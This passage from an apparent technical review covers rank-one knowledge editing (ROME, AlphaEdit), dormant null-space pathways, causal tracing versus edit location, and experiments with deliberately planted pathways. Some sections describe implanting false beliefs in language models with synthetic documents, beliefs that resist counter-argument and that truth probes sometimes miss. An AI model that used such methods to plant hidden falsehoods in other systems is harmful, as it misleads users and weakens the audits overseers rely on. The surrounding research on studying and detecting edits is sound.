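where α is a number, W⁺a is the shortest hidden vector that W maps to a, and u is any vector in the null space of W. (W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W.) The intervention then adds −α(v·x)a. For this to match the edit, v·x has to be close to −(b·x)/α.

The vector a determines the row-space part of v up to the factor α. W maps the null-space part u to zero, so u can be chosen to give the projection v·x the required value. Makelov and colleagues chose u to minimise the variance of the difference between the two interventions, and tried several values of α.

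The free part is most useful for an edit whose b lies entirely in the null space. Setting u = −b/α then makes the intervention add

(b·x)a − α²(W⁺a·x)a

The first term equals what the edit adds, and the second shrinks towards zero as α does. A patch of this kind can therefore imitate an edit almost perfectly if the edit measures only along disconnected directions, although v has to be very long. If b also has a row-space part, u usually can't reproduce that part directly, but can approximate it where activations in the two spaces vary together.

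For the test, Makelov and colleagues used ROME to rewrite one fact in each of their pairs with the other fact's answer, and then computed the matching vector v. They compared the two interventions by rewrite score, which measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability an intervention achieves:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

A score of 1 means the model now gives the new answer a probability of 1. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the relaxed patch and the ROME edit had similar scores and changed the model's output by similar amounts overall. In those layers, v was also nearly parallel to b (the sign of v doesn't matter, because v and −v define the same intervention). Removing the null-space part of v reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001.

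Much of this collapse follows from the algebra. Without u, the intervention adds only −α²(W⁺a·x)a, and Makelov and colleagues report that α² = 0.05 typically worked best. At the subject's key, the ROME edit adds exactly a. For the row-space part to match that, W⁺a·k would have to be about −20, and the construction isn't designed to produce such a value. The test confirms that the imitation relies on the null space, but it is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 XL itself recalls facts than the collapse suggests.

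The comparison is also limited because Makelov and colleagues measured only the rewrite score and the overall change in output. They say that a fuller test would check other facts that ought to change along with the edited one. In addition, the close match begins at layer 20, slightly later than the layers around 18 where Meng and colleagues found that edits generalise best.

### An edit to the toy network

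The toy network shows what the choice of b changes. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), its output weights are W = (0, 2, 1), and it returns x. Suppose we want the output 5 when x = 1. The key is k = (1, 0, 1) and the current output is 1, so a = 5 − 1 = 4. The remaining condition, b·k = 1, requires the first and third entries of b to sum to 1.

One solution is b = (1, 0, 0), which measures the disconnected first unit and changes the output weights to (4, 2, 1). Another is b = (0, 0, 1), which measures the faithful third unit and gives weights (0, 2, 5). On the normal state (x, 0, x), both edited networks return 5x.

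ROME's rule for choosing b doesn't single out one of them. The first and third units always hold the same number, so every b that meets the condition, whatever its second entry, gives the same b·x on every normal state and therefore the same variance. Σ also has no inverse here. For such cases Makelov and colleagues recommend its pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest solution, b = (½, 0, ½), and splits the edit between the first and third units.

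The three networks differ once the first and third units hold different values. The table shows their outputs when an intervention sets the third unit to z, and when it sets the first unit to zero.

| b | Edited output weights | Output on a normal input | Output with third unit at z | Output with first unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | 5x | 4x + z | x |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 5) | 5x | 5z | 5x |
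| (½, 0, ½) | (2, 2, 3) | 5x | 2x + 3z | 3x |

Steering by α along the third unit also has a different effect in each network, raising the output by α in the first, 5α in the second and 3α in the third. The networks behave the same on normal inputs, so success on those inputs can't show which unit an edit depends on.

The toy edit is less selective than a real one. We asked only for a new output at x = 1, but the edit multiplies the output by 5 for every x. All normal states lie on one line, so no choice of b can confine the edit to one input. In a real layer, keys for different subjects point in different directions, so ROME can choose a b that gives about 1 for the Eiffel Tower and, ideally, almost 0 for everything else.

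### What different edits measure

Real rank-one edits vary widely in what b measures. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one that changes a single column of W, so b picks out one of the layer's 3,584 hidden units. The edited layer subtracts a fixed vector in proportion to that unit's activity. The vector is intended to separate doubt from progress in mathematical reasoning.

An edit can also come close to ordinary steering. *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits* (Fischetti, 2026) studies a pair of rank-one edits that stop a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from getting stuck in repetitive thinking. They raise its accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems from 9.5% to 67.4%. In one of the two edited layers, b·x averaged −0.79 on looping tokens and −0.70 on productive ones, so the edit pushed both kinds of text almost equally, even though an optimisation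 method had chosen b to make the edits act on looping text and leave productive text alone.

Fischetti then replaced each optimised b with one that measured only the eight hidden units with the steadiest activity, and the model scored 67.0%. The edit evidently works as a nearly constant push along a, which is what a steering vector provides. Fischetti didn't test a constant push of the same size, but in an earlier trial on 128 problems, the model scored 57.8% with steering and 62.5% with the edit, a difference that could be due to chance.

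The example also shows that activations needn't average to zero, although the least-variance account of ROME assumes they do. If they did, no edit could give a nearly constant push. ROME computes Σ without subtracting the mean, so its formula still penalises such a push. On real activations, the formula minimises the average squared size of the change rather than its variance.

Other methods deliberately build on what a component already does. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into small rank-one edits across many attention heads and hidden MLP units. In each edit, a points along the steering vector and b along W^Ta, where W is the component's output matrix. In an attention head, this strengthens or weakens whatever the head already writes along the steering vector, so the edit doesn't need a new pathway. At matched performance on other tasks, the method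 beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

### When an edit connects a disconnected direction

In ROME, by contrast, b depends on the key and Σ but not on the layer's existing weights W, so nothing prevents b from lying in the null space of W.

Take a direction n that W discards, so that Wn = 0. After the edit,

W′n = Wn + (b·n)a = (b·n)a

Unless n is perpendicular to b, activity along n, which was disconnected from the layer's output before the edit, now adds a to it. In the toy network, the edit b = (1, 0, 0) does this to the first unit. The unit's output weight rises from 0 to 4, it supplies four fifths of the output on every normal input, and setting it to zero restores the original answer. An investigator who examined only the edited network would be right to call this unit part of the network's mechanism.

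Unlike a patch, which leaves W unchanged, a rank-one edit builds the measurement along b into the weights, so the edited model activates the pathway by itself whenever the subject comes up. An illusory account of the original model can therefore lead to an edit whose pathway is real in the edited model.

The new pathway also leaves evidence that an auditor could look for. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's update can help identify which layer someone has edited. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME suppresses redundant pathways to the old fact without erasing them, so the edited model can still contain the means of recalling the old answer.

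Makelov and colleagues accept such new pathways in an edit and object only to concluding from ROME's success that the edited layer had stored the fact. They present their algebra as an explanation for Hase and colleagues' 2023 finding that edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

Meng and colleagues had drawn roughly that conclusion, saying their results confirmed that middle MLP layers store factual associations. Beyond the success of single edits, they had evidence that edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where restoring activations had also recovered the right answer. But edits there should work well even if the fact is stored elsewhere, because later attention heads collect information about the subject from that token.

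When Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME, restored the output of one MLP layer at a time, the effect was generally negligible, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together to get the results they report. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that replacing one layer's whole hidden activation with another subject's hardly affected the answer. These results make it hard to credit any single layer with producing the answer, yet a ROME edit in one layer reliably changes the answer. The edit must therefore do more than swap that layer's usual contribution for another subject's, and its success is poor evidence of what the layer contributed before.

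## Fact-editing experiments: where edits work and how well they hold

Editing a layer with ROME can change the model's answer even if that layer contributed little to it, so the best layer to edit may not be the one where the model recalls the fact. Researchers had often assumed that these were the same layer, and many had edited a component to confirm that it was responsible for a behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no connection between where the model recalls a fact and which layer is best to edit.

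### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing is the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, in which they added noise to the subject's name and then restored selected activations. Hase and colleagues expressed the result as the share of the right answer's lost probability that came back:

(P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one part of the network raised that probability to 0.5, the part would score 0.54, the fraction of the lost probability it recovered (0.499/0.922).

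Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) already completed correctly. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the highest score across all tokens as the middle layer's tracing effect. ROME and its successor MEMIT work well in layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

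They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer to each prompt, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. The rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

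These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. Average scores were very high everywhere except the last layer, so most of the variance is presumably between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. Rephrased prompts are a better test because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in their scores, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. So the explanation for the result can't simply be that every layer holds a little of every fact, at least as far as tracing can detect.

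Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems and three methods besides ROME: MEMIT, which spread the change over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table gives the most additional variance that tracing explained, under any of the four methods, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

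| Editing problem | What the edit should achieve | Largest addition from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | A false answer replaces the right one | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it would give to a noisy subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | The right answer becomes less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | The right answer becomes more probable | 1.1 |
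| Fact forcing | The model gives the right answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 |

Fact forcing resembles causal tracing most closely, but it has little practical use. Tracing was almost useless for erasure, the edit that seems most likely to benefit from knowing where a fact is located.

Causal tracing helped to show that ROME should target the last token of the subject's name, and Hase and colleagues don't dismiss it. They conclude that finding which activations carry a fact, as tracing does, is different from finding where an intervention would best change that fact.

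Later studies mostly agree, though some find that tracing scores and editing success are related across layers or word positions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that extends the result to more models, and proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing scores had fallen. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that layers and word positions with higher tracing effects also gave better edits. The last two papers compare layers or word positions in general, whereas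 Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact.

### Edits at random places

Successful edits are also weak evidence about where a model represents a concept broader than a single fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing steering method that trains a detector on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, then adds a steering vector at each of the 16 heads with the most accurate detectors.

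Wang and Veitch scored the model by multiplying the truthfulness of its answers by their informativeness. Steering the 16 selected heads beat steering random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness than it seems, because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the detectors. A head with a poor detector probably also received a poor vector.

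To remove this bias, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained rank-one changes to the matrices that write the heads' outputs into the residual stream. In the notation used for ROME, each change has the form

W + (Wc)b^T

where c is zero except at the chosen heads. Training made truthful answers more probable than untruthful ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

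The optimised edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as an unrestricted edit, which could use every head. Edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted edit, though none of the five had an accurate detector. The selected heads did slightly better than random ones only on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

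The restriction to certain heads limits only where the edit writes. Because b can measure the output of any head in the same layer, an edit at one head may rely on information from the others. The result still undermines the usual inference from editing, since an investigator who had tried only the selected heads would have found a nearly optimal edit and might have concluded that those heads represent truthfulness.

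### Why edits work almost anywhere

The dormant pathways described by Makelov and colleagues are one possible explanation. Their argument suggests that nearly every MLP layer has an unused route to the answer, because these layers have a large null space and a full-rank output matrix. If so, ROME should work in nearly every layer, regardless of where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues observed this, but they didn't check whether their edits used disconnected or dormant directions.

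The explanation fits Wang and Veitch's result less well. In Alpaca-7B, the output matrix expands each head's 128 numbers to 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard any of them. A single head may therefore have no null space to supply the disconnected half of an illusory direction. But an optimised edit doesn't need that half, as long as later components respond to what the edit writes.

Another possibility is that the edited layer sends an ordinary signal much more strongly than usual. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that after a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added about 35 times the usual amount to the answer's score. The answer's average probability was 0.87 for edited facts, compared with 0.045 for the original facts before editing. Attention in later layers then contributed far more than usual. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the increase at the edited layer was modest,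 and attention in layers 19 to 21 supplied much of the rest.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also finds that attention in the middle and later layers carries most of the shift to a new answer. The pattern is similar for fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and stating the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. The attention heads that carry an edited fact forward may therefore be the ones that normally carry facts, even if the edited layer doesn't normally send them that signal.

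*One Mask to Rule Them All* adds evidence that different edits work in much the same way. It describes a single trained mask that sets 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero. For 82% of ROME edits not used in training, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one again. Keeping the mask in place during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. The paper concludes that edits share a mechanism that draws excessive attention to the new fact. ROME's formula may account for some of the overlap, though, because Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to the same rarely active directions in every edit.

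Hase and colleagues suggest instead that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and they do not test the idea.

The weak correlation could also arise if tracing results depend on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three examples, but if rewording a prompt often moves the result by several layers, tracing would predict little about single-layer edits even if each fact had a fixed place.

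Hase and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because almost any edit passes a test on the edited sentence. Harder tests might distinguish between them, if edits that work through different routes also fail in different ways.

### Questions that need a second fact

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the answer to "Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test such consequences, and Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE. The MQuAKE tests showed that edited models could recall a new fact accurately but often failed questions that combined it with another, according to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after edits with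 the ROME method, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions with several steps.

The position of the edited fact matters. To answer the question about the river, the model must first use the edited fact and then look up something else about Rome. If the edited fact comes last, the right answer is the word the model was edited to produce.

He et al. tested GPT-J on 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. They suspected that editing only one layer caused the problem. A model tends to identify the intermediate entity in early layers and look up its properties in later ones, so an edit to the second fact may be in too early a layer to help. They therefore put copies of the same edit into as many as six layers. Specificity in the table is the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the right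 answer, measured on 100 CounterFact edits.

| Layers edited | Correct when the edited fact comes first | Correct when it comes second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Average accuracy rose from 16.1% with one edited layer to 31.6% with six, as the single-layer explanation would predict, but the whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact came second. A model that produces the new answer indiscriminately will often get these questions right, and the collapse in specificity suggests that this happened at least some of the time. When the edited fact came first, and repeating the new answer wouldn't help, six edits did slightly worse than one. Six full-strength edits are also much stronger in total than one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of editing more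 layers from the effect of a stronger edit.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) focused on two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first, testing three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 of them. After fine-tuning on a new fact, the models could state it 97–100% of the time but answered only 30% of these questions. Before editing, the models had answered 51–54% of the same questions using their original facts. The fine-tuning changed attention and MLP matrices in every layer, so the problem isn't limited to ROME or to single-layer edits.

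Shi then looked at the activation at the phrase that refers to the new entity, such as "Lena's country" after an edit that makes Lena a citizen of Japan. In the middle layers, where the model begins to use this phrase to look up the second fact, the activation was no closer to the model's usual activation for Japan than before fine-tuning. Shi replaced only this activation with the unedited model's activation for the new entity. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the activation for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

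This patch replaces a whole activation in the residual stream, so it doesn't depend on a learned direction that might be illusory. It shows that the second step still works and that fine-tuning fails to produce the representation that step needs. Training can also correct the failure. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty that pulls the activation for "Lena's country" towards the usual one for Japan. The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-7B, and its last column gives the share of previously correct answers about other subjects of the same relation that stayed correct after the edit.

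| Method | Two-step questions correct | Similar facts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning exercises (CaKE) | 27% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | at least 93% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% |

AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, changes only a few early MLP layers, yet it matched the unedited model on these questions and preserved similar facts best. Changing only a few layers therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from using a new fact in a further step.

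But AlphaEdit's edits led to correct answers on only 2–12% of questions in which the model first had to work out the subject of the edited fact. The algebra of rank-one edits suggests why. If a question only describes the subject and the model identifies it after the edited layers, the match b·x with the subject's key stays small in those layers and the new fact never appears. That failure would come from tying the edit to one name in a few layers, and it could happen whether the edit used a dormant pathway or an ordinary one.

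### How deeply an edited model believes a fact

An edited model may also revert to its original answer when a question casts doubt on the new fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that carefully crafted prompts can cause this in models edited with most current methods. It traces the problem partly to later attention layers, which carry information about the old fact to the end of the prompt.

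The usual tests can hide such weaknesses. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three recent methods. A common scoring procedure gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and has it predict the next token. By this measure, AlphaEdit succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% when the model had to write the whole answer itself. UltraEdit, another of the methods, fell from 89.9% to 58.5%.

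Gu and colleagues then tested the edited models on a choice between the old answer and the new one. The models picked the new answer substantially less often than expected from the usual scores, even for facts they had just output correctly. The researchers interpret this as imitation of the new answer without a change in the underlying memory. But they made the edits one after another in the same model, so interference between edits could explain part of the difference.

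*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison with training on documents. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents (such as news articles and textbook passages) written as if the fact were true. They mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact all the time.

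One test measured whether each model used the false fact in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually applied the false fact. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

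The methods differed more when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted and AlphaEdit models did badly, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning before the answer also made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B.

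Even these beliefs did not hold in every test. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear detectors to tell true statements from false ones. The detectors classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

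Training a model on documents about a fact seems to work better than stating the fact in its prompt, even when the model has been trained to believe what its prompt says. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on documents so that it will adopt whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated argument than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

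The comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't show why edits are shallow, because the methods differ in several ways. AlphaEdit takes single-sentence facts, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into short claims, while the documents presented the whole story in thousands of contexts and spelled out its consequences. The methods also change different numbers of layers. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results, so the number of statements alone probably doesn't explain the shallowness.

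Slocum and colleagues usually trained models on documents with rank-64 LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to each of many weight matrices. Rank-one changes performed much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted strong beliefs after ten. Rank-one changes can therefore support a durable belief, given enough varied training and, presumably, changes to many matrices.

### Edits aimed at a mechanism

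If it matters how an edit changes the answer, an edit to the components that supply a fact should last longer than one that only controls the answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mainly with a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. They fine-tuned only selected components to change which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes.

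Guo and colleagues chose which components to edit in several ways. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it select components by their effect on the final answer. Another method selects the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport. To find these layers, they trained detectors to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the detectors' accuracy rose quickly. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also edited random components and the whole model. Most selections had the same number of trainable parameters.

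On the original prompt, most ways of selecting which parts of the model to edit gave similar results. When Guo and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions instead, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

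Location can therefore affect how long an edit lasts even if it hardly affects whether the edit works at first. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results, because both studies find causal tracing a poor guide to editing, and Guo and colleagues chose their layers by an intermediate result instead of the final answer. Those layers also did better than random selections of MLP components, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from avoiding attention heads.

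The strongest evidence comes from a narrow task, editing which sports athletes play. The researchers could compare resistance to relearning only on this task, because retraining recovered nothing useful after any of the CounterFact edits. They also used detectors to show that edits to the lookup layers replaced the old sport in the model's activations. This adds less support than the multiple-choice and retraining results, because the researchers had chosen those layers with similar detectors.

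Guo and colleagues explain the fragile edits without appealing to a dormant pathway. They find that edits guided by causal tracing mostly alter the components that extract the answer, which are part of the model's ordinary mechanism. The athlete's old sport remains available in earlier layers, so a different question format or some retraining can bring it back. The fragile edits also changed many components and many athletes at once, which shows that an edit can be fragile even if it isn't limited to one association in one layer.

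### Separating the two causes

ROME normally uses a dormant pathway and changes only one association in one layer, and no study yet appears to separate the effects of these two features. Comparisons with fine-tuning on documents change the training text, the number of layers and probably the pathway all at once. The fragile edits in Guo and colleagues' experiments show that neither feature is necessary for an edit to be fragile, but either could still make a ROME edit worse.

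An experiment could separate the effect of the pathway from the effect of the number of layers by varying the two independently. To edit through the ordinary pathway, researchers would identify the layers that look up a fact, then make each edited layer give the Eiffel Tower the output it normally gives a landmark in Rome. To edit through an unused pathway, they would choose b from the null space of W, and a from directions that the layer hardly ever writes but later components can read. They would make each kind of edit in one layer and in several.

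All four edits would need to give the new answer the same probability on the original prompt and disturb ordinary text by the same amount. Otherwise, a difference in strength could be mistaken for a difference in pathway, as it might be in He and colleagues' experiment. The researchers could then repeat each edit with some of its consequences included, such as that visitors to the Eiffel Tower should fly to Rome, to see how much the results depend on changing only one association.

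The tests would be two-step questions whose first step uses the edited fact, a choice between the old and new answers, argument over several turns, and retraining on half of the original facts. If edits fail because they use dormant pathways, edits through those pathways should do worse whether they are made in one layer or several. If edits fail because they are confined to one layer, spreading them across several should help with either pathway. If edits fail because they leave out the consequences of the new fact, adding those consequences should help all four edits.

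One of the four may be impossible in an ordinary language model. Swapping one layer's whole hidden activation hardly changes GPT-2 XL's answer, so an edit that keeps one layer within its normal range may be too weak to install a new fact. The experiment needs a model in which a fact is known to pass through one layer while another route is unused. Researchers would probably have to train such a model themselves.

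## Experiments with inactive pathways planted on purpose

Researchers can add an unused pathway to an existing model instead of training a new one. Liu and Chen (2026) did this with four pretrained language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Because they had built the pathways, they could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. Nobody can do that in an ordinary model, so the dispute over illusory directions has relied on indirect evidence.

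The idea has a precedent in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which describes a small "fooling circuit" that researchers can insert into an image classifier. One of the circuit's units responds to feathers in natural images, but when researchers generate an image to show what the unit detects, they get a donut. *InterpBench* (2024) also makes the right answer known in advance, but does so by training transformers to implement a chosen circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. Liu and Chen's models keep the mechanisms they learned in training, so an intervention can succeed either through those mechanisms or through the planted pathway.

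### How the pathways stay silent

The four models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the gender task, the model should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". In the agreement task, it should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Each intervention changes the residual stream at the subject noun or the last token, and succeeds if the model switches to the answer that fits a contrasting prompt, for example one about a queen.

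A planted unit reads the input x to an MLP layer two or four layers after the intervention. Its activity is

max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a direction of length one and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt. Suppose that u·x never exceeds 3 on these prompts and has a standard deviation of 1, and that b is 3.4. The unit is then silent on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that raises u·x to 4.4 activates it. Liu and Chen set the strength of most units so that overshooting by one standard deviation would change the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 20.

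Each modified model received 24 of these units. Half read directions in which activations normally vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Some units push towards the answer that usually accompanies their input, and others push in a random direction.

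Liu and Chen built four families of pathways, which differ in where the units' output goes.

| Family | Where the output goes | What is unusual when the pathway is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write straight to the residual stream | Units that are otherwise always inactive |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a large effect on the answer | That neuron can leave its normal range |
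| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of these neurons can leave their normal range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its normal range | Only the combination of values |

The first three families are called visible because someone who knew the normal range of every neuron could detect the pathway when it was active. An in-range pathway can't be detected by looking at any single neuron.

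To label an intervention, Liu and Chen computed the logit difference with the pathways on and again with them off. An intervention counts as pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the new answer's lead. For example, if the new answer leads by 4 with the pathways on and by 1 with them off, the pathways supplied three quarters of the lead, though the model would have given the new answer without them. If the new answer instead trails by 1 with the pathways off, the intervention is also a wrong-mechanism success, because it would have failed without them. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. Some of these were on unmodified models, which had no pathways to switch off, so they received no label.

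### What a search finds when a shortcut exists

When Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the modified models, most successful patches on the gender task worked through the visible pathways. The table gives the share of successful patches that were pathway-dominated, and its ranges cover the three visible families.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
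|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

Liu and Chen tested the directions on prompt pairs that DAS had not trained on, so overfitting can't explain these successes, though it is a serious objection to some earlier evidence. The shortcut is part of the modified model and works on new prompts. They attribute the lower shares on the agreement task to the strength of the models' own signal there, although in the larger models the planted signal often prevailed anyway.

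A second search barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, namely the 32 along which activations at the site vary most and the one DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, this restricted search succeeded on at most 1.3% of examples in the unmodified models. With visible pathways planted, it succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. From the success rates alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model also represents gender outside its main directions.

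These results show that an intervention can have a high success rate on new prompts while relying almost completely on a pathway that no benchmark prompt activates. The percentages don't measure how often DAS finds illusory directions in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen chose the pathways' strength without matching it to anything observed in a real network. Fewer searches would presumably settle on a weaker or less accessible pathway.

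### Pushing a direction too far

A direction learned before the pathways existed can also activate them. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied the directions to the modified ones, scaling each patch by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. On the gender task with visible pathways, 39–63% of successes were pathway-dominated in the Pythia models, 31–60% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 56–77% in GPT-2 small. On the agreement task, the share was 2–24%.

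This matters for steering because the intervention can exceed the range seen on real inputs. Grant and colleagues note that some published patching experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. A direction that carries the right feature at ordinary strength may therefore work partly through another mechanism at high strength.

However, the design makes this outcome likely. The thresholds are less than one standard deviation above the highest normal value, and half the units read directions that an oversized patch can easily reach. An ordinary model might have nothing comparable just outside its normal range. Liu and Chen also don't break the result down by patch size, so it doesn't show how large a patch can safely be.

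In GPT-2 small, the pathways also seem to have made the oversized patches less reliable. The patches succeeded 39–47% of the time with visible pathways, compared with 70% with the in-range family, which they rarely relied on. A likely reason is that some units push in random directions, and an oversized patch can activate those as easily as the helpful ones.

### Why distance from normal activations is a poor guide

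If illusory directions work by taking a model outside its normal range, measuring how far a patched activation lies from the activations that real prompts produce might detect them. Liu and Chen tested several such measures as detectors on successful interventions. They scored each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

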